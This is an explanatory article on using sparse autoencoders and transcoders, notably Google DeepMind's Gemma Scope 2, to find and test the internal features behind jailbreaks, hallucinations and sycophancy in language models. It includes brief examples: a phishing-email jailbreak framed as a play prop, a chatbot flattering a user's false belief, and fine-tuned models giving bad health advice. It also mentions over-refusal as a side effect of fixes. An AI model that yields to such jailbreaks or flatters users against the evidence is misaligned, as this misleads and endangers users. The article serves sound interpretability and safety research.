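# Using sparse autoencoders to debug jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy in language models

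## What sparse autoencoders are and what debugging with them means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The raw activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites it as a short list of active units, some of which a person can read as concepts, such as idioms or online scams. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers examine the insides of neural networks to work out how they produce their outputs.

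SAEs are appealing partly because an engineer who knows which concepts are active when a model misbehaves might be able to repair it. On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released a large free collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 language models. In the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company's interpretability team said it hoped researchers would use the tools to speed up "practical and robust safety interventions against issues like jailbreaks, hallucinations and sycophancy".

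A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a phishing email, but write it when the user asks for the same email as a prop in a stage play. A hallucination is a made-up claim that the model states confidently, such as an exact birthday for an obscure chess player. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user against the evidence. A model might correctly say that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon when nobody has stated a view, but agree with a student who says it is and asks for a second opinion. Experimenters often build test cases this way. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used a language model to add a user's false belief to ordinary questions, and collected answers with and without it.

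In all three examples, a nearly identical prompt can produce the right behaviour. The chatbot refuses the request when it is stated plainly, and it can answer correctly about the Great Wall. Something inside the model must differ between the good run and the bad one, and debugging aims to find it.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the Gemma 3 models, this list has between several hundred and several thousand entries. A layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts read from a running activation, the residual stream, and add their results to it. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones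 before it, so the model computes it the same way whether it is reading the text or writing it. This property, which *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) relies on, lets an investigator run the saved transcript of a failure back through the model and study the activations.

The individual numbers in an activation mostly don't stand for single concepts, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that this can happen. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three.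 When the features were rare, it represented more than two, with overlapping directions.

Overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the readings for its neighbours shift slightly. This does little harm when features are rare, because two neighbours are seldom active at once and a nonlinear step can set small stray readings to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative value. As both features become rarer, a decoder that cuts off values below zero recovers almost all of the variation in each, while no purely linear decoder recovers more than half.

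It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. A neuron that responds to several things is also weak evidence of superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network can have perfectly separate feature directions that don't line up with its neurons. Either way, someone looking for a single jailbreak neuron probably won't find one. They would have to look for directions in the activation space instead, and nobody has a list of those.

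### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE is a way of producing such a list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for the December release, define it with two equations. Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the SAE have M units, with M much larger than n. The encoder computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

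The M units are the SAE's latents. Each row of the matrix W_enc gives one latent a score for how well the activation matches it, and the bias b_enc shifts the scores. The function σ then sets weak scores to zero. In Gemma Scope 2, σ is the JumpReLU, which keeps a score if it exceeds that latent's own learned threshold θ and otherwise sets it to zero. The result, f(x), is a list of M strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent in the model's activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds the results and the bias b_dec to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

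McDougall and colleagues call the learned unit a "latent" and the concept it is supposed to match a "feature". The distinction is worth keeping because the two may not match.

Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active latents, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Earlier SAEs penalised the total strength of the latents instead. Using a count and a threshold allows whether a latent is active to be set separately from how strong it is. For Gemma Scope 2, the developers replaced the plain count with a penalty on the squared difference between the count and a target. They also penalised latents that fire very often, which eliminated every latent that fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

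An invented example, far smaller than any real SAE, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is x = (3, 0.5) and the SAE has three latents, with directions A = (1, 0) for medical questions, B = (0, 1) for a user who has stated an opinion, and C = (0.6, −0.8) for cooking. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, all biases are zero, and the thresholds are 1 for A and B and 2 for C.

A scores 3 and B scores 0.5. C scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, although the text has nothing to do with cooking. This score is interference, caused by the overlap between C's direction and A's. C falls below its threshold of 2 and B falls below its own threshold, so only A stays active and f(x) = (3, 0, 0). The decoder returns x̂ = (3, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0.5) and a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55.

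Lowering B's threshold to 0.4 makes B active. The SAE then rebuilds the activation perfectly, but the loss is 0 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is worse than before. On this activation, training therefore favours an SAE that drops the user's opinion, which someone investigating sycophancy would want to know about. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and it has no term for concepts, safety, or how the model later uses the activation.

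### Labels, transcoders and attribution graphs

Training an SAE doesn't label its latents, so researchers collect texts that activate a latent to work out what it might mean. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a latent that apparently tracks idioms, since it fires on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "socks" in "knock their socks off".

When there are hundreds of thousands of latents, people give this job to another language model. In the procedure of McDougall and colleagues, the labelling model reads passages that do and don't activate the latent, then writes a short explanation. To test the explanation, a model uses it to try to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a shuffled list. Latents that fire rarely tend to score better on this test.

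The test checks only when a latent fires, so it doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output. It is also easy to infer too much from when a latent fires. Google DeepMind illustrated the 2025 release with a latent for online scams and fraudulent emails, under a caption about how the model determines that an email may be fraudulent. But the highlighted phrases include "spot a scam" as well as "Nigerian Prince", so the latent could be tracking scams as a topic, whether the text is a warning or a fraudulent email. Other evidence would be needed to show that it represents the model's judgment that an email is fraudulent.

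Knowing which latents are active also doesn't explain how one leads to another. Researchers use transcoders to study this. While an SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder uses a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of computation. If researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one transcoder latent on another becomes linear, and they can calculate how much each contributed. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output, so the latents don't have to represent the simple part of the MLP's work. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

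In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to build a "replacement model", in which the transcoder latents stand in for the MLPs. For an 18-layer test model, their best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of the prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as easy ones on which it was more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in as fixed quantities and freeze the attention patterns, so that the output matches the original exactly.

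An attribution graph maps which latents influenced which others on a given prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. The weight of an edge is the strength of the source latent times the weight of its connection to the target, so a source of strength 4 with a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's score. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning cuts the number of nodes by about a factor of 10 while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes.

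One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group, through latents for saying that word's first letter, to latents for saying "DAG". The word National has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by steering the model's attention, which their method does not explain. Their method can also reproduce the model's output through a different mechanism from the model's own, so they test a graph by pushing the real model along a latent's direction and checking whether other latents and the output change as the graph predicts. They generally did, with some deviations.

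Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models, with the caveat that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. A later review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes several limitations. The graphs are "execution traces" of single prompts, so one can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds in general. In many cases, reconstruction errors take up so much of a graph that nobody can trace the important paths through it. Graphs also explain why a model did what it did but not why it didn't do something else, which is a problem for debugging jailbreaks, where the question is usually why the model did not refuse.

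### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Training SAEs for every layer of a modern model is expensive, which kept much of this work inside large companies. To change that, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released the first *Gemma Scope* in July 2024, with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total. The SAEs covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

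Nearly all of these SAEs were for base models, which continue text and have had no training as assistants. Only the 9-billion-parameter chat model had its own SAEs, at three layers, and they were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. The base-model SAEs transferred fairly well. Substituting their reconstructions into the chat model harmed its predictions only slightly more than using the dedicated SAEs did. The base-model SAEs scored worse than the dedicated ones on a direct measure of reconstruction, and Lieberum and colleagues guessed that chat training adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token on average. If so, a base-model SAE could represent features for refusing or flattering poorly.

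Gemma Scope 2 covers the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. It has SAEs for three sites at every layer: the output of attention, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after the MLP. For the chat versions, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on conversations. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the Gemma models wrote the responses, so the training included the kind of text in which a chatbot goes wrong. Producing the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

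| Tool | Coverage | Number of latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | every layer, three sites, all sizes | 16k or 256k |
| SAEs, wider choice | four layers per model | 16k to 256k; up to 1M for the residual stream only |
| Transcoders | every layer, all sizes | 16k or 256k; also 64k at four layers |
| Crosscoders (SAEs trained on several layers at once) | four layers together, all sizes | 64k to 1M |
| Cross-layer transcoders | all layers together, 270M and 1B models only | 256k or 512k |

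Each size comes in versions with different target numbers of active latents, from about 10 to 150 per token. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 256k latents, 30 to 60 of them active, for finding features behind a behavioural trait, and the transcoders for attribution graphs. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the model card for the chat version of the 4-billion-parameter model, also suggests 64k latents. Readers can browse safety-relevant latents of the largest chat model, without computing anything themselves, on a public website, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

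Google DeepMind promoted the release partly by saying that some behaviours appear only in larger models, but the cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest (see the last row of the table). Anyone tracing a jailbreak in the 27-billion-parameter model therefore has to use single-layer transcoders, which McDougall and colleagues found to give less compact graphs.

The announcement expressed only a hope, but Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation tells developers that the toolkit "allows researchers to" debug jailbreaks or hallucinations. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues list "detecting or fixing jailbreaks", understanding why jailbreaks succeed or fail, and understanding hallucinations only as open problems that the tools may help with. They don't list sycophancy. Their evaluations measure how well the SAEs rebuild activations, how often latents fire, how well labels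 predict firing, and how compact the graphs are, but not whether anyone can debug a chatbot with the tools. They add that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE.

Jailbreaks were already on the 2024 list, where Lieberum and colleagues asked for improvement over "fair baselines", meaning simpler methods applied properly. Google DeepMind has since lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, but other SAE suites have followed, including *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

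### Detected, explained, fixed

A programmer debugs a program by reproducing the fault, finding the line that causes it, changing that line and running the tests again. Lindsey and colleagues use the word similarly for language models, where the aim is to address a known problem, for example by changing the training data. Work on SAEs often stops partway through this process, and it is easy to mistake success at one stage for success at all of them. For example, an imaginary latent labelled "deferring to the user" might fire while a chatbot agrees with the student about the Great Wall, but finding that latent would complete only one stage.

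The latent detects sycophancy if it reliably fires on sycophantic answers and stays inactive on honest ones. Showing this requires measuring how often it misses sycophantic answers and how often it raises false alarms, using examples that played no part in choosing the latent, preferably including some of a different kind. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples, may work as well with less effort, so the two should be compared. According to Mallagundla and Patel, the evidence on whether SAEs make better detectors is contested. Their own system is a clear example of detection alone. It reads the latents of Gemma 3 models and assigns each token of a response to one of seven business topics, such as law or customer service, so an operator can see that the model has gone off topic but not why.

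Explaining the failure takes more evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from a feature being present in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe only supports a claim near the bottom, because a network may contain information that it never uses. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring how behaviour changes. For the imaginary latent, that means weakening it while the model runs, seeing whether the model now corrects the student, and checking that weakening an unrelated latent doesn't have the same effect. This would show that the latent is a cause of the failure, but a full explanation would also cover what in the prompt activated the latent and how the latent changed the answer. It would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that weakening the latent makes the model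 contradict everybody.

A fix should be judged by the model's answers. The failure has to become rarer on new prompts, which for jailbreaks should include prompts from attackers who know about the defence. The fix also has to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, since a model could avoid jailbreaks by refusing every request or avoid sycophancy by disagreeing with every user. Evaluations should therefore report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the failures prevented.

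Explaining a failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for fixing it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a method that deliberately selects latents without consulting their labels, and acknowledges that reading individual latents as mechanistic explanations "remains quite challenging". An engineer could also understand a failure but have no good way to remove it, for example if the latent behind the Great Wall answer also lets the model accept a justified correction.

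## Finding the features behind a failure and testing that they cause it

An engineer who wants to explain a failure starts with transcripts of it and an SAE that may have a quarter of a million latents. Published investigations narrow down the latents in roughly the same order. Researchers collect examples with and without the failure, choose where in the model to look, rank the latents, and read the texts that activate the top few. They then change those latents while the model runs and check whether the failure changes.

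### Measuring the failure and building a contrast set

The engineer first needs a number that goes up when the failure gets worse. If the failure shows in a single token, the model's own probabilities supply one. For example, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a small model chooses verb forms with the metric

m(x) = log P("are" | x) − log P("is" | x),

where x is a prompt such as "The teacher". A similar metric for the Great Wall question could compare "Yes" with "No" at the start of the answer.

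Failures that span a longer stretch of text need a grader. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024, *Do I Know This Entity?*) counted how often a model declined to answer factual questions by searching its answers for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*) had GPT-5 grade whole answers against a rubric. A phrase search takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misses refusals with unusual wording.

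The next step is to build a contrast set of paired or matched inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in the behaviour under study. The choice of pairs limits what can be found. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", which picks out the parts of a model that deal with the landmark. Comparing the first prompt with its Italian translation picks out the parts that track language. Neither comparison can reveal a part that responds equally to both prompts in its pair.

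For the Great Wall failure, one could compare the same question with and without the student's false belief, but those prompts also differ in length, and only one contains an opinion. Adding a version in which the student states a correct belief would help, because a latent that fires on both beliefs is probably responding to opinions in general.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a three-way contrast of this kind to study the tendency of small chat models to answer questions like "what fascinates you?" with the same few philosophical words. For one model, they collected 1,633 answers with those words, 367 answers without them to the same sort of question, and 1,994 answers about recipes and car repair. They scored each latent on how well it separated the first group from both of the others. A latent that only tracked introspective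 questions would separate the first group from the answers about recipes and car repair, but not from the 367 answers to similar questions.

Another option is to keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled repeatedly from models that misbehaved only some of the time. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Both answers in a pair come from the same prompt, so the prompt's wording can't explain the difference between them. The method doesn't work for a failure that happens every time.

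Leaving out unclear cases also helps. Ferrando and colleagues called an entity, such as a film or a basketball player, "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used 50% of the data to find latents, 10% to set the steering strength and 40% for the final test. Without this split, the engineer would test latents on the same examples used to select them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and a wider range of prompts for confirming.

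### Choosing the layer, the token and the SAE

Most of this work uses the residual stream near the middle of the model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with. Evidence from smaller models fits the choice of layer. Ferrando and colleagues scored the latents at all 26 layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and found that the separation between known and unknown entities peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

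An engineer can also find the layer before using an SAE through activation patching, which means saving an activation from one run and copying it into another. Patching the whole residual stream, one layer and one token at a time, shows where the difference between two prompts starts to affect the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting at this coarse level and moving to smaller units later.

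The choice of token matters because a latent may fire on only one or two words. Ferrando and colleagues measured latent activations at the last token of an entity's name, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. When the relevant words could be anywhere, researchers take each latent's maximum or average activation over the text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for harmful intent in prompts to a chat model and found that the maximum generally worked best. Using activations at the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole prompt there.

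A probe that reads only one token position can miss important latents. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used a probe that read only the final token. In three of their four models, the probe predicted little or no effect for about a third of the selected latents they ablated, although a gradient calculation estimated a noticeable effect. Almost none of these latents fired on the final token.

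If a search finds no latent for a failure, the model may still represent the concept behind it, because the SAE may have missed that concept. A wider SAE has more latents and so more chances to contain the one that matters, and Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the features. They still explained 71% of the variance, because they had learned the most frequent ones. One of the three was JumpReLU, the design that Gemma Scope 2 uses.

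Wider SAEs also have drawbacks. They have more latents to test, and they can split one concept across several of them. Many latents in a very wide SAE may be useless. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Sparsity is a smaller concern. Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction but leaves more latents to inspect for each token. McDougall and colleagues found that doing so caused no significant drop in how well labels predicted when latents fired. In steering experiments on Gemma 2, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found signs that SAEs were usable with either few or many active latents.

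The remaining choice is between an SAE trained on ordinary text and one trained on conversations. The first Gemma Scope SAEs were poor at detecting harmful prompts, and Smith and colleagues suspected that this was because the training data lacked conversations. They trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and separately fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches improved detection by about the same amount, but neither matched a linear probe. They recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on some chat data, as Google DeepMind later did for Gemma Scope 2.

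Base-model SAEs can still be good enough for debugging a chat model. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents with SAEs for the base model, and steering with those latents changed how often the chat model declined to answer. A base-model SAE also suits comparisons between versions of a model, since the same latents can describe both. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used an SAE with 2 million latents, trained on the GPT-4o base model, to see how fine-tuning on bad advice changed a model. For a Gemma 3 chatbot, the chat SAE is the natural starting point, since both kinds are freely available.

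### Ranking latents by how they fire

The simplest ranking compares average strengths. If f̄ᵢ(bad) is the mean strength of latent i on the failures and f̄ᵢ(good) its mean on the good examples, the score is

Dᵢ = f̄ᵢ(bad) − f̄ᵢ(good).

This takes one pass through the data. It favours latents that fire strongly, so a weak but reliable latent can rank low, and a few extreme examples can raise a latent's rank.

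Ferrando and colleagues avoided both problems by counting how often each latent fired, however strongly:

sᵢ = (share of bad examples on which i fires) − (share of good examples on which i fires).

They computed this score separately for players, films, songs and cities, then ranked each latent by its lowest score of the four, so a latent that recognised only obscure basketball players would rank low. They also removed latents that fired on more than 2% of tokens in random text. Counting how often a latent fires misses latents that fire on every example but more strongly on the failures.

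Researchers who sort latents only by the largest increase in activity can miss those whose activity fell. The OpenAI researchers first looked at the latents whose activity rose most after the bad-advice training and found some related to misaligned personas. When they later looked at the largest decreases, they found latents related to helpful assistants, which also affected the model's behaviour. Decreases may matter more for a jailbreak, where researchers want to know why the model didn't refuse.

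Neither score takes account of how much the examples vary or how many there are. A statistical test does. Welch's t-test, for example, divides the difference in means by its estimated uncertainty:

tᵢ = Dᵢ / √(vᵢ(bad)/n(bad) + vᵢ(good)/n(good)),

where v is the variance of the latent's strength in each group and n is the number of examples. The test converts tᵢ into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the latent had the same average strength in both groups. Since latents are zero most of the time, a rank test, which uses only the order of the values, is often safer.

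Testing thousands of latents produces many false positives. Suppose an SAE has 65,000 latents and none is related to the failure. At the usual 5% significance level, about 0.05 × 65,000 = 3,250 of them will still pass. An engineer who read the top 20 would find some with suggestive labels and could easily make up an explanation based on them.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a latent would need a p-value below about 0.0000008, which a small contrast set may be unable to produce. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more forgiving. The engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

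p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/m,

then keeps the first k latents. With α = 0.05, no more than 5% of the latents kept should be false hits on average. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, this guarantee relies on the tests being independent, and related latents often fire together.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen estimated how big the largest difference between their groups of answers tends to be by chance. They shuffled the answers at random into groups of the original sizes, recalculated the difference for every latent, and recorded the largest one, repeating this 200 times. Shuffling whole answers keeps the relationships between latents intact. They also resampled the data 500 times to see which latents stayed in the top 50.

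Corrections like these can remove most of the candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested 512 very active latents for a link with the sentiment of a text, comparing each with a synthetic copy that had no such link. With a target of 10% false hits, 129 latents passed, and about 13 of those would be expected to be false.

### Ranking latents by their effect on the output

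A latent can pass every test above and have no influence on the answer. In a small example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates of an activation always have the same value on natural prompts, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate therefore predicts the output perfectly on those prompts, yet changing it alone doesn't affect the output. Data about when the coordinates fire can't show which one the model uses. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any score based only on activations and outputs.

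The direct solution is to change each latent and measure what happens. The effect of setting latent i to a new value fᵢ′ is

Eᵢ = m(x with fᵢ set to fᵢ′) − m(x).

This takes a separate run of the model for each latent, which is too slow for a large SAE. Attribution estimates it from a gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to small changes:

Eᵢ ≈ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∇m).

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction and ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, so dᵢ · ∇m is the change in the metric for each unit of extra strength. If the latent has a strength of 3 and each unit adds 0.2 to the metric, removing the latent should lower the metric by about 0.6. According to Marks and colleagues, computing this estimate for every latent at once takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

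Dupre la Tour and Mossing adapted the method to whole answers. They measured how much each latent's direction contributed, at each token of the prompt, to the probability of the answer that the model gave:

δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ)((a − ā) · dᵢ),

where a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the log-loss, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. They averaged δᵢ over the prompt and subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one. The prompt is the same in both cases, and so are its activations, so a comparison of firing on the prompt would find no difference at all.

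They then compared the top 100 latents by this attribution score with the top 100 by difference in activation. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the attribution scores came from good and bad answers by one model, while the activation scores compared that model with a separate, well-behaved one.

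Guo and colleagues tested the difference more directly on four models and eleven simple tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. Gradient estimates correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in 91–97% of cases where it had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%, partly because the researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong. In one example, Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first on a firing-based score barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but in every model and task, latents chosen by attribution had larger effects on new prompts than latents chosen by correlation,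 rank tests or probe weights.

Attribution is inaccurate when the metric doesn't change linearly with a latent's strength. Suppose a latent has strength f = 6 and the probability of a bad answer is 1/(1 + e^−f). The probability is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat there, so attribution predicts that removing the latent will lower the probability by 0.015. Removing it actually lowers the probability to 0.5. Marks and colleagues reduce this kind of error with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the old value and the new one. Attribution can also be inaccurate when the change in strength is large. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum observed strength, the result differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents.

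A latent with zero strength also gets zero attribution if the planned change is removal. In a jailbreak, that would hide a refusal latent that should have fired but didn't. The engineer can instead set fᵢ′ to the latent's strength on the plain request, which the model refused.

Researchers often combine the two approaches, shortlisting latents by their firing and then narrowing the list by their effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept the 300 latents with the greatest contrast in activation, then discarded those with too small an effect on the output, which left between 75 and 300. On one Llama model, the second filter removed nothing. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that dropping latents with little effect on the expected words improved steering more than dropping the same number at random.

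Even a good ranking of individual latents may not give the best group. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the top 50 latents from each of several rankings and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these groups steered the model better than the original top 100.

### Reading the latents and the question-mark case

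The engineer now has perhaps 20 latents and can read their labels and the texts that activate them. Texts that activate a latent weakly are worth reading as well as those that activate it strongly, because Smith and colleagues found that small activations often don't seem to fit the interpretation. The examples in the contrast set on which the latent fired are also worth reading, since they gave it its high rank.

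Smith and colleagues wanted to detect prompts from users who intended harm, including prompts with a jailbreak added. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless, everyday ones from Alpaca, then looked for the latents that best separated the two sets. One of the best seemed to be a latent for question marks.

This didn't make sense as a sign of harmful intent, so they re-examined the data. Only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A detector could do well on this dataset by treating everything without a question mark as harmful. It would flag "Write a recipe for tomato soup" but not "How do I write a phishing email?"

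Neither a correction for multiple tests nor new examples from the same two sources would have caught the mistake, because the difference between the two sets was real. The latent revealed the mistake because a person could tell what it represented. Smith and colleagues found other accidental differences, including prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the formatting to remove them.

The researchers also made the harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. They added jailbreaks to harmful prompts so that some no longer looked harmful, and they wrote harmless prompts that did, such as one asking how many words a harmful request contained. They held out two jailbreaks and two ways of making harmless prompts look harmful from training, and used them in the final test. An engineer can apply the same idea to sycophancy by including examples where the user is right, so that agreeing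 isn't always the wrong answer.

Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, although they might have by reading the data. They also noted that Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a probe. The cleaned data presumably helped the linear probe that later beat their SAEs. Since the fault was in the prompts, an SAE for a different model could have revealed it too. Using an SAE to debug a dataset in this way is useful before anyone tries to debug a model with that dataset.

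A latent can have a convincing label, and even be useful for steering, without matching a unit that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts had to stay at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of how well labels fit, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

A latent's label can also depend on how people produce it. In Dupre la Tour and Mossing's experiments, the latent with the highest attribution fired most on what GPT-5 described as long political arguments. When they steered a model with it, GPT-5 described the output as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", and they named the latent for that second description. Misleading labels don't affect a method that ignores labels, such as the jailbreak defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*,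 but its user also loses the chance to notice that a latent responds to, for example, a question mark.

### Ablation, clamping and adding a direction

To test whether a latent affects the model's behaviour, researchers edit the activation and let the model continue from there.

The table shows what each edit does to latent A, which stood for medical questions in the invented example earlier. In that example, the activation was x = (3, 0.5), and A had direction (1, 0) and strength 3. The formulas assume that each direction dᵢ has length 1.

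| Intervention | New activation | Result for latent A |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | x − fᵢdᵢ | (0, 0.5) |
| Ablation to the latent's mean f̄ᵢ, here 1 | x + (f̄ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ | (1, 0.5) |
| Clamping to α, here 5 | x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ | (5, 0.5) |
| Adding the direction with strength c, here 5 | x + c dᵢ | (8, 0.5) |
| Projecting the direction out | x − (x · dᵢ)dᵢ | (0, 0.5) |

Ablating a latent is the natural way to test whether a failure depends on it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends setting SAE latents to zero because a value of zero means that the feature is absent. Doing the same to an ordinary neuron is hard to justify, since zero has no special meaning for it.

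Clamping sets the latent to the same strength everywhere, while adding a direction shifts the activation by the same amount however strong the latent already was. Both need a well-chosen strength. Ferrando and colleagues used a validation set to choose large values, about twice the length of the whole activation. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 and chose one for each latent, because they didn't expect the same value to suit every latent.

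Projecting out a latent's direction differs from ablating the latent, even though the two look the same in the table. In the same example, latent C, for cooking, was inactive, so ablating it changes nothing. But the activation still overlaps with C's direction by 1.4. Projecting C out turns (3, 0.5) into (2.16, 1.62), which more than triples the second coordinate, which represents the user's opinion. Ferrando and colleagues made this kind of edit permanent by changing the model's weights so that no layer could write to the chosen direction. An effect from such an edit shows that the direction matters, but the latent may have been inactive.

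For clamping, Jørgensen and Hansen compute the edit in a way that makes the role of the reconstruction error visible. They first calculate the error e = x − x̂. They then change the latent, decode the new list of strengths f′, and add the error back:

x′ = x̂(f′) + e.

Everything except the edited latent cancels out, which leaves x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ, as in the table. Without e, the model would receive the SAE's imperfect copy of the activation. In the example, ablating A would then give (0, 0) rather than (0, 0.5), deleting the user's opinion as well as the medical topic. If the model stopped flattering the user, the engineer would wrongly conclude that A caused the flattery.

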